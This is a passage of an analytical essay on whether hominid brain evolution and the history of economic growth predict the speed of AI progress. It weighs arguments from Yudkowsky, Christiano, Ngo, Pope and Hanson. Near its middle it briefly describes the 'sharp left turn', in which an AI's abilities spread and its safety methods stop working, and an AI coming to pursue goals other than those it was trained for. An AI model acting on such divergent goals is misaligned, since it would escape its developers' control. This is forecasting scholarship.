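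Brain volume is a poor measure of ability among living people too. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain some of that. Human brains are now about 11 per cent smaller than the Ice Age average, but few people take this as proof that human ability has declined.

Elapsed time is also a doubtful measure of how hard the search was. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which is ordinary for living species. The long-term trend was more than a thousand times slower, because most of the short-term changes cancelled out. If they had all gone in the same direction, the entire 3.2 million years of growth would have taken about 90 generations, or 2,200 years. No real lineage could have kept that up, given the disadvantages of a larger head and the extra energy a larger brain uses. But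 the calculation suggests that the growth was not slow for lack of larger-brained individuals. Most of the time, selection either did not favour them consistently or could not do so until something else changed.

### Larger brains and better algorithms

Yudkowsky thinks the brain's algorithms, meaning the ways it processes information, had to change. Selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the transition should have taken much less time.

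Yudkowsky's evidence for better algorithms, however, is the growth in brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If further thinking would bring few extra offspring, selection will favour a smaller brain that saves the energy. If it would bring many, selection may favour a larger brain that uses even more energy than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting because the same money buys more light. Since hominid brains grew, Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms had increased the benefit of additional brain tissue, and that the benefits of extra thinking were not falling sharply.

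But a household may also spend more on lighting because its income has risen or the nights have grown longer. Similarly, hominids may have had more energy available, since Tattersall and colleagues point out that stone tools would have improved their diet. Thinking may have become more useful as hunting got harder or rivals got cleverer. Either change could have enlarged the brain with no improvement in its algorithms. The growth shows that the benefits of extra brain tissue outweighed its drawbacks, but not whether better algorithms were the reason.

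Yudkowsky accepts that the argument gives no figure for the returns, but he uses it against the claim that equal gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, since hominid brains grew only about fourfold, not a hundredfold. This works only if the evolution of humans from earlier hominids involved many equal gains. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so someone who counted only two gains could still defend the claim.

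The same reasoning applies when brains shrink. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that improvements in efficiency have recently made human brains smaller and reduced the energy they use. This would mean that the returns on thinking, or on extra brain tissue, had levelled off, though he stresses that it would not mean people had become stupider. If returns did level off, they were weakest at the end of the fossil record, the part closest to any mind beyond the human level. An AI would escape some of the limits on brains, such as the width of the birth canal, but fossils can't show what returns it would get beyond those limits.

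### The missing rivals

Yudkowsky argues that if better minds had become much harder to find, humans should have close competitors. The leading species would have slowed down as its next improvement became harder, and others would have caught up by making the easier improvements it had already made. For example, while hominids were slowly evolving full grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve a simple protolanguage. Yudkowsky contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species have evolved without any of them pulling far ahead.

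For most of their history, hominids had close competitors. Tattersall and colleagues write that several hominid species usually existed at the same time, and that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. The average Neanderthal brain was within 6 per cent of the Ice Age average for *Homo sapiens*. By Yudkowsky's test this is evidence for diminishing returns, but weak evidence, because these lineages inherited fairly large brains from common ancestors and could have stayed close for some time whatever the returns were.

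Another possible explanation for the absence of rivals today is that one species can shut others out of its niche. In 1950 the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the human niche was too broad for more than one hominid species to exist at a time. Fossils have since proved him wrong about the past, but *Homo sapiens* is now the only hominid left. A poisonous frog doesn't stop a snake from becoming poisonous, but hunters who spread across the world with good weapons compete with any similar species for food and land. Such hunters could have ended up alone whether better minds were getting easier or harder for evolution to find.

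A species also won't catch up unless selection pushes it in the same direction. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* had small brains long after larger-brained relatives had evolved. Chimpanzees may likewise have gained little from a slightly better grasp of language. The AI researcher Paul Christiano bases a broader argument on the fact that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that now set humans apart.

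### Mutations with tiny benefits

Yudkowsky also argues that natural selection could not have continued for long if its improvements had brought only tiny benefits. Mutations with smaller advantages spread less often and more slowly, according to the fixation formulas. If the benefits had fallen a thousandfold, he says, improvements would have failed to evolve at all, rather than just arriving more slowly. Even if selection on hominids became a hundred times faster, each successful mutation must still have brought a worthwhile advantage.

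However, the advantage in those formulas is measured in offspring, not ability. Suppose a typical early mutation improves ability by 1 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in ability brings 1 per cent more offspring. Later, when hominids compete mainly through intelligence, a typical mutation improves ability by only 0.1 per cent, but each 1 per cent gain in ability brings 10 per cent more offspring. Both mutations have an advantage of 1 per cent and spread equally well, although the later one improves ability by only a tenth as much.

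Yudkowsky recognises this possibility and gives the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. But he thinks it would take a "baroque" reading of the record to find diminishing returns. That is too dismissive, since he also accepts that hominids came to compete more through their brains. If ability mattered more for having offspring, smaller improvements in ability could still spread.

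Yudkowsky's point about anatomy is more persuasive. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with many small adjustments, even though selection on hominid brains may have been far stronger than on those of earlier animals. He argues that this is because mutations that depend on each other have to spread one after another, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. Stronger selection makes each mutation spread faster and lets more independent improvements spread at the same time, but the interdependent ones still have to spread in order. A tenfold increase in selection may therefore have produced less than a tenfold increase in useful search.

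### From constant to rising selection

The strength of selection matters so much because Yudkowsky changed his mind about it. When he withdrew the claim of acceleration in 2006, he still said that hominid progress "certainly wasn't logarithmic", meaning that successive equal gains had not taken exponentially longer. In 2008 he still treated selection's power as roughly constant.

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky dropped the assumption that evolution's optimisation power was roughly constant. He thought it almost certain that selection for intelligence had increased, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success would depend on having good ones. He noted in a footnote that accelerating gains would normally suggest that improvements had become easier to find, but if selection was also getting stronger, "we cannot strongly conclude this".

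He still maintained that returns had not diminished. But rising selection can hide diminishing returns just as it can imitate increasing ones. Suppose that ability doubles in each of three equal periods, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. Any of these histories would produce that record:

| History | Selection in each period | Gain per unit of selection | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant selection, increasing returns | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 40 | 0 |
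| Rising selection, linear returns | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 1 |
| Steeply rising selection, diminishing returns | 10, 40, 160 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 2 |

The difference would matter greatly once minds began to improve themselves. With λ = 1, the first history would lead to a vertical asymptote, but the last would lead only to linear growth.

On Gingerich's line, brain volume grew about 3.5-fold in the last three million years. With volume as the unit, optimisation power would have had to grow 3.5-fold over that time to hide a β of 1, and 12-fold to hide a β of 2. Yudkowsky considers a possible thousandfold increase in selection on brains since *Homo erectus*. That increase, if spread over the whole three million years, could hide a β of about 5.5. His claim that returns did not diminish therefore depends on an upper limit on how much selection rose, which nobody has measured.

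There is some evidence that selection for larger brains did intensify. Püschel and colleagues interpret the different rates of brain growth across species as different intensities of selection, with the fastest growth in later species. They suggest that larger brains may have formed a feedback loop with social life, culture, technology or language. Ben-Dor and Barkai describe a general form of this loop, in which a lineage's response to a problem makes the problem bigger. They propose that this happened as prey became smaller, because hunters who kill off the largest animals must then live on smaller ones, which are harder to catch in sufficient numbers. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that competition among hominids drove the growth, because it was so irregular and took place in separate lineages at once.

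If there was a loop, better brains would have strengthened selection for still better ones, and the hominid record would not be a clean example of an optimiser unaffected by its products. λ would have been above zero, and only the difference between β and λ could be inferred from the growth curve. This would weaken Yudkowsky's evidence about difficulty more than his contrast with AI, because larger brains did not change how mutation and inheritance work.

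### Selection in the last 40,000 years

Geneticists can look directly for recent changes in selection. John Hawks and colleagues, in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), used 3.9 million genetic markers from living people and found that selection had accelerated greatly over the last 40,000 years. They also tested whether the rate could have been constant. If selection had been fast enough throughout human evolution to explain all the recent variants, people would have less than a tenth of the genetic variation they have. In a university news article, Mattmiller (2007) reports Hawks's estimate that selection over the past 5,000 years was about 100 times faster than in any other period of human evolution.

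In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks attributes the acceleration to new pressures from farming, cities and diseases, and to larger populations, which supplied more helpful mutations. Both make natural selection more powerful without changing how it works. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the claim had shocked him, but pointed out that much of the change probably involved traits like the ability to digest milk and wheat rather than intelligence.

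Ancient DNA lets researchers follow gene variants through time instead of inferring their history from living people. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people from the last 18,000 years. It identified 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly pushed a variant in one direction, and estimated that there were more than 3,800 such cases. The strength of selection often changed. For example, a variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis became more common until about 3,000 years ago and then declined.

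Other counts are much lower. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found 31 signals of selection in 7,244 people from five world regions, 24 of them in Europe. They attribute the gap between studies mainly to different standards of proof. They estimate that even in Europe they would detect only about half of the variants with a 2 per cent advantage. They too found that the strength of selection on many variants had changed over time.

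The most relevant evidence for the hominid argument comes from polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rising score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, though a language-related score stayed level.

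These scores are only a rough guide to the minds of ancient people. Researchers estimated the variants' effects in modern industrial societies, but most people in the populations that were evolving could not read. The variants linked to test scores also overlap heavily with variants linked to diabetes risk, so selection may have acted on something other than thinking. Migration can also change scores without any selection. According to *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, published in 2024, height differences between northern and southern Europe reflect ancestry rather than selection. Akbari and colleagues corrected for this kind of error, and they still found a similar trend in the score for years of schooling when they used effects measured in East Asia, where population history is different.

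The way the scores changed weakens the argument about tiny mutations. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the trends in test scores, income and schooling were no longer statistically significant. Selection had slightly changed the frequencies of many existing variants, most of which had effects too small to detect individually. A trait can therefore improve through many changes that each look almost worthless, before any of them reaches fixation. This is easier for a trait that many genes adjust slightly than for new machinery with interdependent parts.

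Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume over the same period, so measuring brain volume from fossils could miss whatever was changing. Their data cover only the last 0.6 per cent of the time since the oldest skull in Gingerich's series, so they can't show how strong selection was when *Homo erectus* evolved. But the strength of selection changed within a few thousand years, which makes constant selection a poor default assumption.

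### The lucky lockpickers

Even a perfect record of hominid evolution might be misleading, because it comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. If intelligence almost never evolves, the planets where evolution did not produce it have nobody to study the failure. Yudkowsky discusses Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 analysis of this problem and uses an example about lockpickers to illustrate it.

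Suppose that a large number of lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, one after another. Some of the locks take ten hours to open on average, and the others take a hundred. Nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed were lucky with every lock, and for them the hundred-hour locks took about as long as the ten-hour ones, roughly 50 minutes each. A successful lockpicker who looked only at these times could not tell which locks were harder.

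In the same way, a short wait for an evolutionary step doesn't prove that the step was easy. But successful lockpickers should find that they opened the hard locks at fairly even intervals over the time available. If life passed five hard steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took four million years or less is only about 1 in 200. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to be a plausible hard step. The case is less clear for the 50 million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans, because on the same assumptions a hard step has about a 6 per cent chance of taking that long or less. The origin of life and the first multicellular organisms are better candidates for hard steps.

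This is a good answer to the worry that humans owe their existence to one extremely improbable mutation in the last few million years, but it doesn't address luck in the environment. The lockpickers wait for rare events, whereas intelligent observers might instead need a rare run of conditions that kept favouring larger brains despite their drawbacks. Similar animals on other planets might have faced weaker selection and stopped at the level of *Australopithecus*. Observers should then expect to find strong and rising selection in their own past, even if it was very unusual.

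## Humans, chimpanzees and the inference to AI

Humans and chimpanzees diverged several million years ago and still share most of their brain structure, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. The human lead is evidence about how AI will develop only if the problem developers face is similar to natural selection's.

### From evolution's difficulty to an engineer's

Yudkowsky gets from evolution to AI by claiming that engineers should find each step towards a better mind no harder than evolution did. Natural selection can't plan, whereas an engineer can hold a whole design in mind, imagine how it would fail and fix it before building anything. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very efficient, and one spins inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes the fuel that cells run on. But evolution has produced them only a handful of times, because half a wheel is of little use to an organism.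 Yudkowsky also asks readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement in car engines since the Model T had only a 4 per cent chance of spreading, and took a thousand generations if it did.

If engineers do have the easier task, a step that was quick for evolution should be quick for them too. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another 90 years to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million to get from there to modern humans. He also argues from anatomy, comparing human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees also have. He thinks that anyone who could bake the cake should manage the icing.

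But the 90 years would not break his rule. Animals appeared about 600 million years ago, so engineers who got from there to *Homo erectus* in 80 years would be about 7.5 million times as fast as evolution. At the same ratio, the remaining 1.8 million years would take them about three months. If they took 90 years instead, they would still be 20,000 times as fast as evolution, and each step would still have been easier for them. Predicting a short second step therefore requires the ratio to stay roughly constant, which is a much stronger assumption than his rule.

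Yudkowsky sees this gap and replies that the ratio could change so sharply, but that nothing we have observed suggests it would, so the possibility deserves a low probability. His own examples make it look less far-fetched, because in them the ratio varies a great deal from one problem to another. Wheels were nearly out of reach for evolution but easy for engineers. Complex cells and many-celled bodies may each have taken evolution about a billion years, yet engineers have no special trouble making complex things out of complex parts. Self-replication may be hard for both. Its first appearance is a candidate for one of evolution's hard steps, and he mentions in a footnote that engineers have yet to build a machine that fully copies itself.

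If the 80 and 90 years came true, Yudkowsky would also conclude that people must have found a way to match *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, just as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. AI has since developed in roughly this way. Language models learn from human writing, and they could write computer programs while still failing at tasks any child can do. Nobody can name the year AI passed the level of *Homo erectus*, so the test can't be run as he set it up.

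### How much of the lead belongs to the brain

The comparison also assumes that better brains produced the human lead, but some of it may have come from humans' much larger population and their ability to tell one another what they have learned. Yudkowsky compares the problem to dividing a portfolio's 20 per cent return between shares and bonds. Just as a larger contribution from shares leaves less for bonds, the more of the lead we credit to population and writing, the less we can credit to the brain's design. If the ability to accumulate knowledge made most of the difference, a better brain might bring no comparable gain, because a species acquires that ability only once.

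He answers that humans may have only just acquired it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and schooling, while AIs might transfer whole skills directly and run thousands of copies of an Einstein. He also considers the opposing possibility that the first bit of sharing matters most. Suppose a group's achievements depend on its numbers multiplied by the share of knowledge its members pass on. A thousand creatures that pass on 1 per cent would score 10, and a hundred million that pass on nothing would score zero. A thousand that pass on everything would score 1,000, but a hundred million that pass on 1 per cent would score a million. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which came long after people began to share knowledge but seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did.

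Another possible one-time gain is the capacity for abstract thought. On this view, a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything, and there is no higher level to reach. Yudkowsky finds this less persuasive. He argues that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so humans can't be far past any such threshold.

He points out that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that new gains have kept coming. He doubts that so young a species has already passed all the important thresholds, especially since humans can't rewrite their own code or expand onto new hardware. That is a good reason not to treat the human level as a ceiling. But he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains, so we can't infer from the human lead over chimpanzees how much the next gain would bring.

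### A target that moved

In his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano accepted that humans had pulled ahead quickly but gave a different reason for it. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* traces the idea to that post and its name to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed it in 2020.

Christiano argued that chimpanzee evolution does not mainly select for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, which only partly overlap with the skills that help a chimpanzee. There may therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at science but that evolution would not select for, because they would not lead to more offspring. At some point in hominid history, selection began to favour such abilities, and the available improvements then spread quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such improvements along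 the way, and their progress should be smoother.

Wolves similarly stayed wary of people for as long as wariness kept them alive, and some became dogs within thousands of years once people favoured the tame ones. The speed of that change is evidence that selection changed, not that tameness has a threshold. In the growth equation, a jump like this comes from a rise in P, the power applied to a trait, and leaves β, the trait's difficulty, unknown.

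Christiano gave two reasons why selection for culture came so late. Evolution can't select skills for their benefit to an animal's distant descendants. And culture mostly benefits groups, whereas selection acts largely on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay written in reply, argues that an optimiser's target matters less than how ability varies across the space of possible designs. Evolution moves through that space by small steps. If ability still rose suddenly, some small changes in design must produce large gains, and a process that aims directly at ability should find them sooner, because it looks for the changes that raise ability most. The essay adds that developers aim at narrower substitutes for intelligence, such as scores on particular tasks, because nobody can measure intelligence itself. It concludes that evolution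 is weak evidence for sudden progress.

Whether ability rose steeply, though, depends on whether time is measured in years or generations. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, so ability could have risen gradually from each generation to the next and still look abrupt in the fossil record. This is only partly reassuring, because a training run can adjust a neural network that many times in weeks, and nobody knows how many such adjustments are equivalent to one generation of ape evolution.

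The point about substitutes is a stronger objection to Christiano's case. Evolution selected for survival but also produced the ability to do science. Developers would be in much the same position if they trained a system to do well on one kind of task and it turned out to be good at many others.

### Would chimpanzees have taken to culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo split the argument into two claims. He gave a probability of 50 per cent to the first, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along, and 30 per cent to the second, that developers will keep pursuing every simple change that makes AI much more useful. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15 per cent. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, because he was not confident that these were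 the right questions.

To judge the claim about evolution, he asked why chimpanzees lack culture like ours despite their good memories and complicated social lives. He found three possible explanations and guessed how likely each was to be the most important.

- Culture may be of little use until a species is already good at other things (40 per cent).
- Culture may have been useful all along, while selection for it stayed weak (45 per cent).
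- Cultural skills may be too complex to evolve without many earlier adaptations (15 per cent).

Weak selection is the only explanation that fits Christiano's argument well. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies, so the first steps towards language may bring an individual little benefit. Ngo doubted that this was a complete obstacle, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often first among relatives. But he found it plausible that people could breed chimpanzees to have useful cultural skills in a few thousand years, which would mean that evolution could have made the necessary changes quickly if it had selected for them.

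The explanation based on usefulness starts from how reliably animals copy one another. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. Small gains in memory or attention can therefore make culture far more valuable, especially when copying is already reliable. If unreliable copying held chimpanzees back, the jump from chimpanzees to humans comes from how culture works rather than from what evolution happened to favour, and AI could make a similar jump. The same is true if cultural skills depend on many other skills, since an AI that already had the others might acquire the missing one quickly.

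If a simple change would have given chimpanzees culture, Christiano can say that evolution wasn't selecting for it, while Yudkowsky can say that a simple change can transform a mind. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing what happens when selection favours culture from the beginning. Ngo imagined breeding monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation and asked whether they would advance smoothly. He leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

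Ngo responded to the claim about developers by pointing out that researchers overlook things too. Many of them gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) described the limits of simple ones. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it would help an ape. If an idea goes unnoticed while computing gets cheaper, discovering it later could bring a larger jump than discovering it earlier would have. Christiano could reply that big jumps are rare in the history of technology. Ngo thought AI might be an exception, because developers set up a training process and see what it produces instead of designing a neural network's inner workings themselves.

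### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds* and then argued with Christiano, who wrote it, by text chat. The published transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), shows how much they had in common. In Christiano's "slow" take-off, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4 per cent.

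Yudkowsky objected to the idea that slightly smaller effects must come before enormous ones. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but not 10 per cent of the human impact on the world. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth of Amazon. He argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained many abilities at once, a few changes must have been enough to produce them all. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that a small change to a mind's design can produce a large gain in capability.

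He granted part of the changing-target argument, agreeing that because evolution selected neither species for general usefulness, progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. But he rejected the conclusion that it would be smooth. He was right, because removing one reason to expect a jump is not itself a reason to expect steady progress.

Christiano's positive argument was that when many people in an industry spend heavily on improving something, they soon use up the easy gains, so sudden leaps come mainly where little money was spent before. He saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook the best human Go players, as the result of a large laboratory moving into a field that individual programmers had led. He expected that by the time AI became dangerous, investment in it would be too heavy for anyone to leap ahead like that. Yudkowsky answered that the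 decisive work might happen in a neglected area, as with the Wright brothers, who spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport.

The two also disagreed about how self-improvement would start. Christiano expected AI eventually to double the speed of the whole field of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the speed would approach infinity within a year of the first doubling. His view therefore allows for an explosion, but implies a period of warning before it. He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. By the same reasoning, culture should have overtaken biological evolution when it became equally fast, rather than when it was already vastly faster. Yudkowsky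 asked exactly when in hominid history that had happened, and Christiano could not give a date.

Yudkowsky based his own timing on the comparison with Fermi's reactor and its sharp threshold. He also noted that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building simple AI systems in about 10,000 years, an instant by evolution's standards. He suggested that a mediocre self-improving AI might precede a great one by only a month, or even an hour.

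Such conversions depend on where one starts counting. Ten thousand years is a 700th of the seven million years since the earliest hominids, which corresponds to about five weeks of the 70-year history of AI research. Counted from the first animals, the same 10,000 years would correspond to about ten hours. Nothing in biology favours either starting point.

They then tried to agree on a bet. Christiano predicted that AI coding assistants would get steadily more useful, with revenue starting at less than $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. Christiano replied that anyone who allows for both outcomes can't also claim that events like AlphaGo have proved him right. Yudkowsky said that 10 per cent economic growth clearly caused by AI would count in Christiano's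 favour. He could offer no comparable sign for his own view until shortly before the end of the world, partly because he expected regulation to limit AI's effect on the economy until then. That makes his reading of the chimpanzee case very hard to test in time to be useful.

### Culture and the bottleneck of the genome

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution should carry no weight in forecasts of AI progress. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

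Pope notes that nearly everything most animals learn is lost when they die. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes only one to the genes. Brains had long been improving gradually, but their learning suddenly began to accumulate across generations when human culture let people pass some of it on. Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation.

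Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and throwing away what each has learned. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to give the learning system billions of times the resources of the process that shapes it, and then leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps.

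His figure of 100,000 treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody has measured either in terms of the other. The history is also uncertain. Other animals pass on some of what they learn, since their young copy adults. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. If this way of passing on learning existed long before humans, culture must have needed something else to accumulate, perhaps language, larger groups or a first few ideas worth copying. A species that lacked only the right ideas could have changed very abruptly when it found them.

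AI probably also has a bottleneck of its own. When Pope wrote, chatbots did not carry over what they had worked out in one conversation to the next. A way to combine what millions of copies learn during use might preserve a good deal of learning that would otherwise be lost, though nobody knows how much of it would be worth keeping.

Pope describes two ways AI progress could still become very fast. AIs could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that both look much like culture, since people also work out better ways to train other people and create material for their children to learn from. Pope expects a smaller jump than the human one, because neither route would suddenly introduce an optimiser many times faster than anything before it. The response answers that many copies of an AI researcher,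 all running at machine speed, would be such an optimiser.

The response also disputes Pope's treatment of evidence. If human abilities had risen slowly and evenly over millions of years, people would have taken that as a sign that AI would progress gradually too. So for anyone unsure why humans pulled ahead, the actual history must count at least a little against gradual progress. It would add nothing for someone certain of Pope's explanation and certain that it doesn't apply to AI. But the explanation is far from certain, so the human case keeps some weight, though not much.

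If Pope's account is right, it weakens one of Yudkowsky's two lessons from evolution and strengthens the other. The human lead over chimpanzees would no longer suggest that better brains were easy to find, but it would be an example of the nature of progress changing when a faster optimiser took over from a slower one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use evolution to argue that an AI may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide almost none. Pope had rejected this kind of comparison in 2023. He argued that modern people are new systems that learned from different experiences, not a system that trained in one environment and then moved to another.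 According to the response to Pope, this is not very reassuring, because it would make an AI's goals depend heavily on the details of its training. The dispute bears on whether a powerful AI would be safe, but not on how fast it would improve.

### Four forecasts and the record to 2026

| | Main reason humans pulled ahead | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A few changes to the brain opened up many abilities at once | A threshold, which earlier systems may give little warning of |
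| Christiano | Selection began to favour science and culture only late | Steadily more useful systems, then ever shorter doublings |
| Ngo | Unclear, with culture perhaps useless below a certain level | Some jumps, because developers overlook simple changes |
| Pope | Learning began to pass from one generation to the next | No jump like the human one, but faster progress if AIs do research |

Coding assistants have become more useful from release to release since 2021, and by late 2026 they often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. This is closer to what Christiano described than to a leap from useless to dominant. But he underestimated the revenue. Five annual doublings from $10 million would have brought it to $320 million a year, and coding tools now earn billions. Companies also spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. In 2021 Christiano expected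 spending to reach the trillions eventually, and Yudkowsky called that whole picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

World economic growth, however, is still near its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. Steady progress so far doesn't refute him, because his threshold concerns systems that can improve themselves with little human help.

AI progress may also have been smooth because language models train on human writing from the beginning, a cause that neither of them stressed. The models never went through a long period, as apes did, in which their abilities grew while accumulated knowledge stayed out of reach. If this is why AI has had no jump like the human one, the record supports Pope's explanation more than Christiano's, and it is a poor guide to what happens once AI systems start adding to that knowledge faster than people do.

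## Science and economic growth with an unchanged brain

Human culture was Yudkowsky's second example of a weakly self-improving process, because knowledge accumulated while brains stayed much the same. Even unusually late estimates date the modern brain to 40,000 years ago, and according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology made very little progress for most of the time since. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* places the lasting shifts to settled life, farming, cities and states between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, late in the roughly 300,000-year history of *Homo sapiens*. Ancient DNA suggests that selection continued during that time, but a shift of less than one standard deviation in a genetic score is a poor explanation for economic growth that twice sped up more than a hundredfold.

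### Three growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as three overlapping periods of exponential growth. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures come from estimates of population, on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. The version of May 2000 gives these results:

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Growth in output due to the mode |
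|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 480-fold |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 190-fold |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | over 580-fold |

In the model, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Better brains can't explain either jump, because the first farmers and the first factory workers had much the same brains as late foragers.

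In Hanson's explanation of the jumps, some activities always grow much faster than the rest of the economy, but they usually slow down when the economy's total size limits them. Very rarely, one of them reorganises the economy so thoroughly that overall growth speeds up to match. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists set the industrial economy apart. A new growth mode may also need an economy of a certain size or density before it can start, which would explain why it doesn't appear earlier.

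Hanson cites this history as one reason to doubt that a single AI project would leave everyone else behind. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, he argues that farming and industry led to much less inequality than the first spread of life did, mainly because others could copy what the leaders knew.

The model is based on only two transitions, though, and its last mode is partly a projection. Hanson's formula predicted that growth in 2020 would be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, with output doubling every 12.5 years. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, when it reached $74 trillion. Hanson also extrapolated to a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version of the model, which fitted the data almost as well, gave a range of 18 days to four years. The past jumps are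 large enough to make another one conceivable, but they are weak evidence of how fast the economy would grow after it.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration without separate modes. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, total output is A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person therefore falls as the population grows. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that people multiply until income is down to subsistence level, which gives

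p ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

If α is ⅔, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 10 per cent improvement in technology supports 33 per cent more people.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an idea once someone has found it, so technology grows at a rate of g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

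Growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α)

A population that is twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate, so it doubles again in half the time. In the growth equation, β is 0 and λ is 3, and the curve has a vertical asymptote. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population was a little over eight billion.

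The curve failed because population can't grow as fast as technology can. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually outpaces population, so incomes rise, and richer families have fewer children. Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s.

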